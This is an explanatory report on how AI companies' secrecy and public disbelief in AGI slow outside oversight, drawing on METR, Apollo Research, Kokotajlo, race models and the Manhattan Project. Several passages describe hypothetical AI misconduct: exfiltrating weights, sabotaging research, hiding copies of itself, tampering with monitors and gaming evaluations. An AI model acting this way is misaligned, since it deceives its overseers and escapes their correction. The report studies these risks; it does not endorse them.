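# Secrecy and Public Disbelief as Obstacles to Oversight of Advanced AI Development

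## What is hidden, what is disbelieved, and why it matters for oversight

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they mostly decide when outsiders learn about these systems. Several of them aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, gave a US Senate subcommittee the company's definition in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is somewhat less demanding because it covers most work rather than nearly all, and excludes work that nobody would pay for.

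According to an argument much older than today's AI companies, society will be late to govern advanced AI because developers can build and use highly capable systems out of public view, and because many people dismiss the prospect of AGI and so see nothing to regulate. Oversight is the ability of people outside a company to learn what it is doing, judge it and make it change course. Secrecy makes the learning and judging harder. Disbelief, if it interferes at all, weakens the will to make a company change course.

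Pollsters in 2026 have found that the public worries about AI and largely wants limits on it, so something other than disbelief may be holding regulation back.

### From training to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. To train it, the developer runs an enormous computation for weeks or months, adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Suppliers of chips, electricity and data-centre space can tell that something large is under way, and investors may hear more, but none of them can tell from the hardware what the model will be able to do. Often the developer can't either, which is one reason it tests the model internally after training. Staff probe the model for abilities and faults, and the company may invite outside evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute or the research organisations METR and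 Apollo Research, but it decides what they see and when.

Internal deployment, a company's use of a model for its own work, can start before testing is finished and may never lead to a release. Staff may have the model write code, prepare training data or run experiments. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from Apollo Research, found no external oversight of what a model at this stage could access inside the company, which might include computing power, confidential code and the weights of its own successors. Lawmakers have since begun to address internal use, but employees and the people they tell are still best placed to know about it.

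Release means making a model available outside the company, whether to everyone or to selected customers. The developer usually publishes a system card at this point, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards, and independent researchers can start to check the model, though with its restrictions on. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with harmful requests as readily as with harmless ones. Stix and colleagues point out that an employee with such a version can do things that no customer can, even though the underlying model is the same.

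That difference contributes to a company's internal lead, which is the gap in capability or time between its best internal model and the best model the public can use. The rest of the lead comes from staff having newer models. OpenAI has said that its staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. Stix and colleagues collected these cases and conceded that the evidence was thin. It consists of what companies and employees chose to mention about models that had already come to light. Each case also involves a disclosure lag, the time between an event inside a company and the day regulators or the public learn of it.

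An AI model can be dangerous before its release, so secrecy and disbelief matter even while the public cannot use it. Car makers run crash tests before sale because the main danger is to the people who will use the car. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) explains why this pattern fits AI badly. Someone may steal the weights and do harm with them, or employees may misuse the model in secret. The model may also pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research, copying its weights off the company's hardware or persuading people to help it, and it could do some of this during training. A test just before release comes too late for all of these dangers. Theft is the hardest to rule out, because even if a company stops using a model, a thief can take the weights as long as they exist.

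METR argued from the nature of the technology and cited no incident of any of these kinds. Its argument is also stronger for more capable models, since the stolen weights of a weak model are worth little. METR wanted tests for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, forecasts of what the next model would be able to do, tighter security, published policies on internal use and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It did not propose dropping pre-release tests. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has made a fuller case against secret training.

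### What a company can keep secret

A company can conceal that a model exists, what it can do, or what staff use it for, and it can disclose any one of these without the others. In 2026, developers have announced models that they then withheld from release. Outsiders know these models exist but have to take the developers' word for what they can do.

Secrecy about what AI can do causes harm in itself. METR gives the example of an image generator that can produce a photorealistic picture of any scene. People who don't know this is possible are easy to fool because they don't know to distrust photographs. How companies use AI is even harder for outsiders to see than what it can do. For example, outsiders know that Meta's engineers used TestGen-LLM, a tool that writes software tests, internally for Instagram and Facebook because the engineers wrote a paper about it.

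The leading companies no longer hide their goal. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), the researcher Lilian Weng left a start-up she had co-founded to lead OpenAI's work on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, and a company called Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars for the same purpose. Readers of the business press can know what these firms are attempting but may still have little idea how much progress they have made.

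Stix and colleagues give two reasons to expect more concealment. A model that can do the work of AI researchers may earn a company more by speeding up its own research than by serving customers. And if the first company to reach AGI takes most of the market, a company that sells access to a near-AGI model helps its rivals catch up. Both reasons are predictions, and they acknowledge that competition has so far pushed companies to release models frequently. A company that needs revenue also has a motive to sell what it has.

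METR concedes in a footnote that hiding a model's existence or capabilities gives some protection against thieves. Oversight requires some outsiders to be informed, but not the general public. The risk of theft is therefore a reason to keep certain facts from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep them from a regulator who can keep a secret.

### Impossible, remote or unimportant

Disbelief in AGI can mean thinking that it is impossible, that it is remote, or that it would matter little. Helen Toner (2024), a former member of OpenAI's board, told the Senate that people in public and policy conversations often treat AGI as a science-fiction pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while scientists and engineers inside the companies treat it as an entirely serious goal. "Pipe dream" combines the first two views, which are worth distinguishing.

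A tax official who expects AGI within five years may still see no need for special rules, because she thinks it will matter about as much as the spreadsheet did. Her brother may think that AGI would upend everything but see no need for rules yet, because he thinks it is a century away. A startling demonstration of a new model might change his mind by convincing him that AGI is closer, but it would not change hers, because she already expects AGI soon.

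Experts hold versions of these views too. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, which draws on a chapter of his book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered colleagues who saw no cause for concern. A milder version of the view that AGI would matter little is that its effects would arrive slowly, which someone can believe and still think AGI momentous. Axios cautioned that even a rapid leap inside the laboratories could take far longer to transform daily life, since companies have to redesign how they work and governments have to acquire expertise.

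Suspicion of the companies' motives is a different kind of doubt. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* includes the charge that those most vocal about existential risk from AGI have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along. The institute also campaigns for tighter control of AI companies. Disbelief therefore doesn't have to lead to inaction, since a person can doubt the talk of AGI and still demand regulation because of concerns about jobs, surveillance or corporate power.

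### Turing, Good and Barrat

Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, discussed an objection to thinking machines that he called "Heads in the Sand": the consequences would be too dreadful, so "Let us hope and believe that they cannot do so." He wrote that few people put it so openly, but that it affects most who consider the matter and is probably strongest in intellectual people, who value the power of thought most. People who reason this way believe that intelligent machines would matter enormously, and conclude for that reason that they are impossible. Turing thought the objection too insubstantial to refute and suggested consolation instead, perhaps in the transmigration of souls. He did not regard the fear itself as silly, however. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes him in 1951 on a "new danger" which "can give us anxiety".

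Turing also supposed that people who insist a machine will never do this or that have generalised from the machines they have met, most of them ugly and built for one narrow purpose. A few years earlier, when hardly anyone had heard of digital computers, mentioning what they could do without describing how they worked could provoke a good deal of disbelief. His explanation connects secrecy with disbelief in the later argument about AI, though he was not writing about corporate secrets. People who meet only a company's older or more restricted models will judge from those what machines can do.

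Norbert Wiener (1960), the founder of cybernetics, warned that because people are slower than machines, human criticism of machines "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He compared the situation to a driver whose car hits the wall before he can react. By this argument, criticism could come too late even without secrecy or public disbelief.

I. J. Good, a statistician who broke codes with Turing during the war, explained why the stakes might rise suddenly. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, leading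 to an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good found it "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction" (reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*).

Good assumed that each round of design would bring a worthwhile gain, but he did not show that the gains would continue. If they did, and if the design work took place during internal deployment, a company's internal lead would grow fastest where outsiders see least. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century. It was not, and people who have watched such forecasts fail can reasonably discount the next one.

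James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, discussed both secrecy and disbelief in *Our Final Invention* (2013), a book for a general audience. Fourmilab's review of the book (2013) describes a field in which some people pursued AGI openly while others worked in "stealth companies" or in divisions of larger firms. In Mountain Beltway's *A conversation with James Barrat* (2017), Barrat said that stealth companies hide to protect intellectual property, and that films had "inoculated" the public against real concern because the humans win in them. In Smithsonian magazine's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, he gave several reasons for inaction: some experts thought human-level AI too distant to worry about, researchers with military contracts avoided subjects they considered political, and people tend to under-react to disasters in the making, which is known as the normalcy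 bias.

Barrat had little evidence for the secrecy. The one stealth company he described in the 2017 interview, a venture of the investor Peter Thiel that Barrat linked to government surveillance, shows that firms hide products, but not that any of them was close to AGI. In *Our Final Invention*, a review on the Bayesian Investor Blog, Peter (2014) complained that Barrat showed too little curiosity about why experts disagreed with him. The complaint is fair, because when most experts doubt a claim, the claim itself may be weak.

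### Five propositions

Barrat's argument and its modern versions come down to five propositions, each of which could be false while the others are true.

1. An internal lead exists. Dated cases, the testimony of employees and leaked documents bear on this.
2. Outsiders cannot measure that lead. The way to check is to see how much they can work out from company documents, chip purchases and electricity use.
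3. Many people dismiss AGI. Surveys of researchers, forecasters, officials and the public can show how many, and which kind of disbelief they hold.
4. Dismissal weakens the demand for oversight. Experiments that change people's beliefs and then record their support for regulation are the best evidence, because a survey can show only that two opinions go together.
5. Regulation is late as a result. The legislative record gives the dates, and historical comparisons help to show whether secrecy or disbelief caused the delay.

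The first two claims are in tension. If outsiders cannot measure an internal lead, the evidence for it has to come from insiders or from hindsight. The argument about secrecy also does not depend on public disbelief, because hidden development could delay regulation even in a country where everyone expects AGI next year.

"Late" is the most ambiguous word in the list. Lawmakers who face an uncertain danger have an evidence dilemma, a choice between regulating early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late. A legislature may wait because it doesn't believe the danger is real, because it has weighed the evidence and found it too weak, because it has given in to lobbying, or because it fears falling behind another country. These reasons can be hard to tell apart from the outside.

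## Theoretical arguments that secrecy and disbelief delay regulation

### Collingridge and the evidence dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that new technologies are hard to control even when nobody hides anything about them. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time they learn this through use, so much of the economy depends on the technology that change has become "expensive, difficult and time-consuming" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). Collingridge called this the dilemma of control. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that this knowledge comes late because a young technology is still changing and its effects appear only after products that use it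 have spread.

Ignorance and dependence both come in degrees, so there may be a period in which regulators know enough to act and dependence is still low enough for them to do so. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* goes further and argues that Collingridge's dilemma is not a dilemma. For AI, any such period could be short because people are adopting it quickly. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did.

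Collingridge thought that nobody knows enough to regulate a technology while it is still easy to control. But when a company deploys a model internally, it already has some of that knowledge. No customers depend on the model yet, so a regulator who knew about it could restrict it without disrupting much outside the company. The regulator would miss this opportunity if the company kept the model secret, or if the regulator heard the facts and dismissed them.

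Bengio and colleagues wrote their report, with guidance from more than 100 experts, to help policymakers with the evidence dilemma. They warn that a government that moves too soon not only acts with little knowledge but may also entrench measures that don't work, because laws can become hard to change. The report recommends no particular policy, but it gives a reason to doubt that waiting will produce good evidence. Models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so testers may miss dangerous capabilities.

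In 2025 several AI companies had to decide without proof whether new models needed more safeguards. They added them because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Legislators face a harder choice, because repealing a law is harder than removing a company's safeguard.

### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no event will show that AGI is near, although people who think it is far off sometimes propose to wait for one. He compared the problem to how people respond to fires. Most fire alarms are false, so smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of a fire than a ringing bell. Yet people leave when the bell rings and often sit still when they see smoke, as students did in an experiment in a smoke-filled room. Yudkowsky's explanation was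 that everyone knows that everyone else has heard the bell, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected there to be evidence that AGI is near, but no shared signal that would let people act on it without fear of looking foolish.

Yudkowsky thought people would always be able to dispute signs that advanced AI was approaching, because when a machine does something impressive, people learn about the task as well as the machine. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, the main lesson was that a computer could play superb chess with methods that were of little use elsewhere. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, seemed to him to use more general methods, but he conceded that anyone could still argue that Go had turned out to be easier than expected.

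Yudkowsky also considered the reasons leading researchers had given for doubting that AGI was close. They would believe it was close when they could see how to build it with current tools, when their work stopped feeling difficult, or when a machine seemed impressively smart in conversation. But companies pay engineers at the frontier to do what is barely possible, so their work will always feel difficult. And a machine that passed the conversation test might already be AGI. In a later comment on the essay, a reader who found ChatGPT smart in conversation asked whether it was already AGI or whether that impression was wrong.

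Secrecy matters in his argument because peak knowledge can differ from average knowledge. The best-informed team determines when a breakthrough happens, while everyone else judges from their own knowledge. An expert outside that team may honestly report that she can't see how to build AGI, but her report is weak evidence about what the team can see. Another reader, who worked on applications of AI, objected that the absence of any sign of a secret AGI is still some evidence against one. That is right, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much of a company's progress would normally leak.

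The essay's best-known story is about a conference panel where most of the famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one said it could not put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. Another said no system would score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best result was then 50 to 60%, and within months a paper reported up to 70%.

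Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panel's confidence was not based on a worked-out model. The silence is weaker evidence of this than he thought. A football fan may not know which matches a weak team will win next month and still be sure that it won't win the league. Similarly, the panel may have had good reasons to be unsure about small feats and other good reasons to be sure about AGI, although Yudkowsky complained that he had never seen those reasons written down.

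One reader suggested that people leave a building when a fire alarm sounds partly because schools drilled them to. If so, society could pick a somewhat arbitrary signal for AGI and rehearse the response. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni has proposed watching for early warning signs, which he calls canaries. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post about his proposal, argues that these signs help only if they appear well before AGI. A legislature could still create this kind of alarm by passing a law whose duties begin when a model reaches a certain score, but it would work only if someone outside the company could see the score.

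Recent events count against the strongest version of Yudkowsky's claim, that until the very end nobody would be able to call AGI imminent without fear of looking stupid. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI as confident that his company knew how to build AGI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as expecting AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027. Neither man seems to have feared looking stupid. But both were running companies that need investors, so listeners could dismiss their forecasts as salesmanship, and the statements did not serve as a warning that everyone trusted.

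Yudkowsky attributes inaction to embarrassment, but people who ignore warning signs about AI may instead believe there is no danger. If embarrassment is holding them back, they should express more concern in an anonymous questionnaire than in front of colleagues, whereas disbelief should produce about the same answers in both settings.

### How probable is probable enough?

Legislators can act without being sure that AGI is near, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. Suppose acting early causes a loss of C if AGI is not near, waiting causes a loss of D if it is, and the other two outcomes cause no loss. If p is the probability that AGI is near, the expected loss is (1 − p) × C from acting early and p × D from waiting. Acting early therefore has the smaller expected loss when p is greater than C/(C + D).

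If C = 1 and D = 9, the threshold is 10%, and two people who both think the alarm is probably false can make different choices. Someone who puts the probability that the alarm is true at 5% expects to lose 0.95 by acting and 0.45 by waiting, so she waits, while someone who puts it at 20% expects to lose 0.8 by acting and 1.8 by waiting, so he acts.

The formula also distinguishes between kinds of disbelief. A person who thinks AGI is impossible or a century away has a very low p. The tax official who expects AGI soon but thinks it will matter no more than the spreadsheet did has a high p and a very low D. If she puts D at 0.1, she needs to be 91% sure before she acts. A third person may take AGI seriously and still wait because she thinks C is large, perhaps because she fears that early rules would give another country the lead. If she puts both C and D at 9, her threshold is 50%.

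The rule omits several important considerations, chiefly that people can learn by waiting. Suppose that a year's delay would reveal for certain whether the danger is real, and that if it is real, the delay would do harm of only 1 because there would still be time to prevent the rest. The threshold for acting now then rises from 10% to 50%. Secrecy weakens this argument for waiting, because waiting helps legislators only if they learn something during the year. By this reasoning, legislators who know that companies are hiding their progress should act sooner than they otherwise would, or at least demand the information first.

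An early law may also fail to work. If it would prevent only a third of the harm, the threshold rises to 25%, and the person whose p is 20% should wait. If the law is hard to repeal, a mistake lasts longer and C goes up. D is a bigger problem because nobody has measured it. Anyone who sets it at 999 gets a threshold of 0.1% and can justify acting on almost any fear, so most of the disagreement about AGI policy could remain even if everyone agreed on p.

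### An illustration of delay

To illustrate how delays add up, suppose that some measure of AI capability doubles every four months, that a company's internal lead is six months, and that a law takes effect 24 months after it is proposed. In six months the measure grows by a factor of 2^1.5, so the best internal model scores about 2.8 times as high as the best public one. In the 24 months before the law takes effect, the measure grows by a factor of 2^6, or 64.

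If lawmakers start work in response to the best public model of the day, the company's internal lead and the time it takes to pass the law add together. By the time the law takes effect, the best model inside the company is 30 months of progress ahead of the one lawmakers had in mind, a factor of about 181. Removing the internal lead entirely would reduce this gap to a factor of 64, while halving the time it takes to pass the law would reduce it to about 23. On these assumptions, slow lawmaking widens the gap more than secrecy does, and a legislature that spent two extra years doubting that AGI was possible would multiply the gap by another 64.

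The doubling time used in the illustration may not hold. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow or stop for lack of data or energy, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. One of their figures implies slower growth than the illustration does. They report that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If task length triples each year, a six-month lead hides a 1.7-fold increase, and a law that takes 24 months arrives after a ninefold increase.

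Stix and colleagues worked through an example of how an internal model could speed up a company's AI progress. They started from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, meaning that a developer can reach the same performance with a third of the computation. They then supposed that the model "triples" this progress, which they took to mean a ninefold gain each year. Since 9^0.5 is 3, the company would make a year's normal progress in six months. Ninefold is the cautious reading of "triples". If the model let the company do research three times as fast, the yearly gain would be 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, and a year's normal progress would take four months. On either reading, outsiders who assumed that a six-month lead meant six months of ordinary progress would underestimate the lead.

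A model that can work alone for 64 times as long may also be hardly more dangerous, or it may be able to do something terrible that was previously out of reach, so the factor of 64 doesn't measure the increase in danger. Some laws stay useful for longer than others. A rule about models above a fixed size can be obsolete when it takes effect, while a duty to report on a company's best model at the time will still make sense.

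### The case against training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo argued against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. By AGI he means a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task, a stricter standard than matching skilled people at nearly all of them. He thought there was a good chance that someone would train such a system before the end of the decade. He expected that, by default, the company would keep its existence secret for some months while using it to build something better.

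He guessed that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before the company announces it. If capability doubled every four months, the company's actual capability would be 1.7 to 4.8 times what it had announced. Company leaders would have reasons to lengthen the gap, since publicity could bring a backlash, spur rivals or prompt a government to shut the project down. Secrecy would also be easier than in earlier projects, because AGI could do much of the research and fewer employees would need to know.

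This would leave a few dozen people to check whether the system could be trusted. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to heed. They would also have to judge whether the system should always be honest, whether its good behaviour so far was a pretence, and whether to spend time and money on a redesign that might make its reasoning easier to monitor. They would hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them might leak information.

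Kokotajlo thinks this small group will most likely believe its system is safe when it is actually misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers intended. Some faults lead a system to stop people from noticing and fixing them. One such fault could be enough to cause a catastrophe once the system is more capable than its overseers and has wide permissions. If the system is obedient instead, a handful of people will have unprecedented power and may be tempted to keep it, if only to avoid standing trial for the risks they took.

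Kokotajlo's probabilities for the different kinds of misalignment are rough guesses. They add up to 95%, and two of the labels he gives them don't appear in his list of types. The reasoning matters more than the numbers, and its most doubtful assumption is that more overseers would catch what a few dozen missed. Kokotajlo himself says that researchers can't yet measure what goals a trained model has, and without a way to do that, ten thousand people may do no better than fifty. He answers that outsiders would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem, and that part of it would go into finding better methods. That might work, but only if they found them within the months available.

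Stix and colleagues described much the same dangers that month in two scenarios. They cite Kokotajlo's forecasts, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. In the loss-of-control scenario, a company tells a model to improve AI research. The model cuts the cost of training to a third, so its developers give it more computing power and freedom. It then faces ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its goal. Each time it quietly gets around an obstacle, its research goes better and training reinforces the habit. Eventually it starts scheming, which Stix and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. It might hide copies of itself, tamper with the systems that monitor it and sabotage research that could expose it.

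Every step in this scenario is hypothetical. The evidence for it consists of experiments in which frontier models schemed incompetently in controlled settings. Incompetent scheming is easier to catch, and catching it gives developers a chance to fix the problem. The scenario can happen only if a model becomes good at concealment before anyone notices its attempts.

In the scenario of concentrated power, the model does what people tell it to. An executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of it, and AI research speeds up mainly through better software. Since they need little new hardware, outsiders who track chips and electricity see nothing unusual. A traditional coup requires many people to cooperate, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan. An executive with enough capable AI workers could do without most of those people and use the model for persuasion, planning and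 cyberattacks against an elected government.

The two accounts differ on what the government knows. Stix and colleagues argue that the government is in danger because it can't see inside the company, so they want companies to share test results and safety documents with cleared staff and selected government agencies. In Kokotajlo's account, the company has already informed the President to protect itself, and if an employee then raises the alarm, the President regards the employee as a traitor. Secrecy in this account keeps Congress, the courts and the public from acting, and a confidential briefing for the White House would make matters worse.

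Kokotajlo therefore wants AI companies to disclose much more. Once a model reaches an agreed score, the company would publish the results of its best internal models. It would give at least ten thousand outside researchers closely monitored access to every model still in internal use. It would also publish a safety case, an argument for why it is not endangering the public, and let employees criticise it without getting approval first. He admits that bad actors would learn some things sooner, and that secret development may prove impossible, for instance if AGI has to learn from millions of conversations with customers.

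### The case for secrecy

Kokotajlo's proposals would weaken the protection that secrecy offers against theft. Giving ten thousand researchers access would create ten thousand accounts that someone could misuse or steal, even with close monitoring. Disclosure would also help rivals, because knowing what is possible helps them decide where to spend their money.

Within weeks of starting OpenAI, its founders discussed the risk that sharing their research would help the wrong people. In an email to Elon Musk, co-founder Ilya Sutskever imagined a "hard takeoff", a jump in AI capability too sudden for others to respond to. He wrote that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build unsafe AI. He concluded that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer, and that it was "totally OK to not share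 the science". Musk replied "Yup" on 2 January 2016, according to the court copy published by Internal Tech Emails.

OpenAI (2024) quoted the email in a post about its dispute with Musk, but replaced the end of the sentence with an ellipsis. Willison (2024) reproduced the missing words, which say that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Sutskever's argument about safety may have been sincere, but these words show that OpenAI's early openness also had a business purpose, which would lapse once the company could attract staff in other ways. His argument concerns code and scientific methods, and gives no direct reason to hide what a finished model can do or what staff are using it for.

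In *Strategic implications of openness in AI development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom judged openness about safety measures and goals to be plausibly good, both for people alive now and for future generations. Openness about source code, science "and possibly capability" worried him more, because it could tighten the competition just as advanced AI arrives. Developers might then be unable to win if they used any safety method that caused delay or limited performance. He also thought that more openness would mostly do good in the short term. Kokotajlo most wants companies to publish information about capability, which Bostrom included only tentatively among his concerns.

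Kokotajlo once thought that openness was bad for this reason. He changed his mind because he came to believe that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that China's government would find out what was happening whether or not the American public did. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The comparison works less well for competition between American companies, which don't have a foreign intelligence service's spies and might learn a good deal from a public leaderboard.

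### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to examine whether competitors behave more safely when they know less about each other. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

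A disaster is worth 0 to every team. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0, teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

When capabilities are public, the leading team can see how close the runner-up is, and the smaller the gap, the more precautions it cuts to stay ahead. Its safety level equals the gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weaker. When teams don't even know their own capability, they all choose the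 same safety level.

With two teams, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Total ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but no policy can keep a company from knowing what its own models can do, so the realistic choice is between the last two columns. Publicity raises the risk in the first two rows and lowers it in the third, where the teams are less hostile and cutting corners matters more than skill.

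A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, narrows the result further. Its model varies how decisive the race is, or how much a small lead improves a team's chance of winning. Teams that learn about each other may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners on safety. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive, and it starts to reduce the risk as the race becomes less decisive. If Stix and colleagues are right that the first company to reach AGI may take most of the market, the race is decisive, which is when publishing each company's capabilities is most dangerous.

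Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can get in the way of trust, which rivals need to agree to slow down together. The race model doesn't include this drawback. The reference article *AI race* adds that teams told that ignorance is safer may become secretive as a result. In the 2016 journal version, Armstrong and colleagues offered their findings as a guide to policy only if they held up in more realistic models.

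The race model also includes neither a government nor a public. The model, the risk of theft and Sutskever's worry about unscrupulous builders all give little reason to withhold information from a regulator that can keep it confidential. But confidential reports would not address Kokotajlo's fear of a government that knows and keeps quiet. Addressing that fear would require a regulator with the power to stop a project even against the President's wishes, and a way for people outside both the company and the White House to tell whether it had used that power.

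## Historical comparisons: secret programmes and dismissed predictions

Governments have kept some very large technical projects secret, and experts have been badly wrong about what technology would do. People on both sides of the argument about AI cite these cases.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, stayed secret from the public for about three years. Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) gives a peak of 125,310 employees in June 1944. Turnover was high, and he estimates that about half a million people had worked on it by August 1945, or one American in 250. The project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of that year, according to Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013). About 80% of the money went on plants that made uranium and plutonium for the bombs, and 4% on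 Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed them.

Nobody could hide factories of that size, so officials hid what the factories were for, even from most of the workers. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?*, Bill Wilcox, who worked at the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, asked at his job interview what he would be doing and learned only that it was secret. Companies that supply AI developers with electricity are in a similar position today.

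Most of Congress paid for the atomic bomb without knowing it. At first the War Department used money from general army funds. In 1944 it wanted $800 million more, and congressional leaders put this in the budget under "expediting production". Only seven or eight legislators knew what it was for, the reporter Catie Edmondson says in Statecraft's interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. An hour before the secret briefing, one senator got a phone call telling him not to let even his staff know where he was going. When the Speaker of the House saw a congressman who knew the secret talking to a reporter, he privately told the reporter that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter kept quiet.

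Harry Truman, then a senator, led a committee that looked for waste in war production. In June 1943 he asked about a suspicious plant at Pasco, in Washington State, and Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, telephoned to ask him to stop. Truman became President on 12 April 1945 still knowing almost nothing about the atomic bomb project. Twelve days later, in a letter to Truman (1945), Stimson asked to see him about "a highly secret matter". He explained that he had mentioned it once but had not wanted to press a busy man. Truman, who would decide whether to use the bomb, got his first full briefing less than four months before the bombing of Hiroshima.

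By February 1945 the secret was getting harder to keep. In a memo headed *Manhattan district*, Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, told Stimson that with 120,000 people employed, members of Congress were bound to talk. Albert Engel, a congressman on the military spending subcommittee, was threatening to demand an investigation. Patterson had told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know what the project was, but that the most capable companies in the country were working on it. He now recommended showing Engel roughly what the army had spent on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for now. Because Engel was looking for waste, the army could answer many of his questions without telling him anything about the bomb, which shows that oversight of spending can work quite well and still miss the danger.

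Leaks did not expose the project either. An official history counted more than 1,500 cases in which secret information reached people who should not have had it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Most of these seem to have been accidents, but the history also counted about 100 suspected cases of espionage. Stalin learned of the project from spies well before Truman knew about it, and the most important spies were not exposed for years. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design and confessed only in 1950. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, also passed on design details, and the public did not learn his name until the 1990s.

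The US government chose when to make the atomic bomb project public. Truman announced the bomb on 6 August 1945, the day of the attack on Hiroshima, and six days later the government published a technical account, the Smyth Report, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Wellerstein points out that the report focused on physics, which scientists in other countries largely knew, and left out the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering that would have helped someone build a bomb. An AI company could similarly publish what a model can do without revealing how to train it.

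In the summer of 1946, within a year of the announcement of the atomic bomb, Congress passed a law putting atomic energy under civilian control. This is good evidence that secrecy can delay regulation, because almost nobody in Congress had known before the announcement that there was anything to regulate. It isn't conclusive, since a Congress at war might have left the bomb to the army even if it had known.

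### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons for much longer. It had been developing them since 1928, and in 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans their development, production and stockpiling. A few months earlier, its leaders had approved a massive expansion of the programme, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). Much of the new work took place at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. The whole programme had 40 to 50 facilities, some of which were ready to start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if war seemed near.

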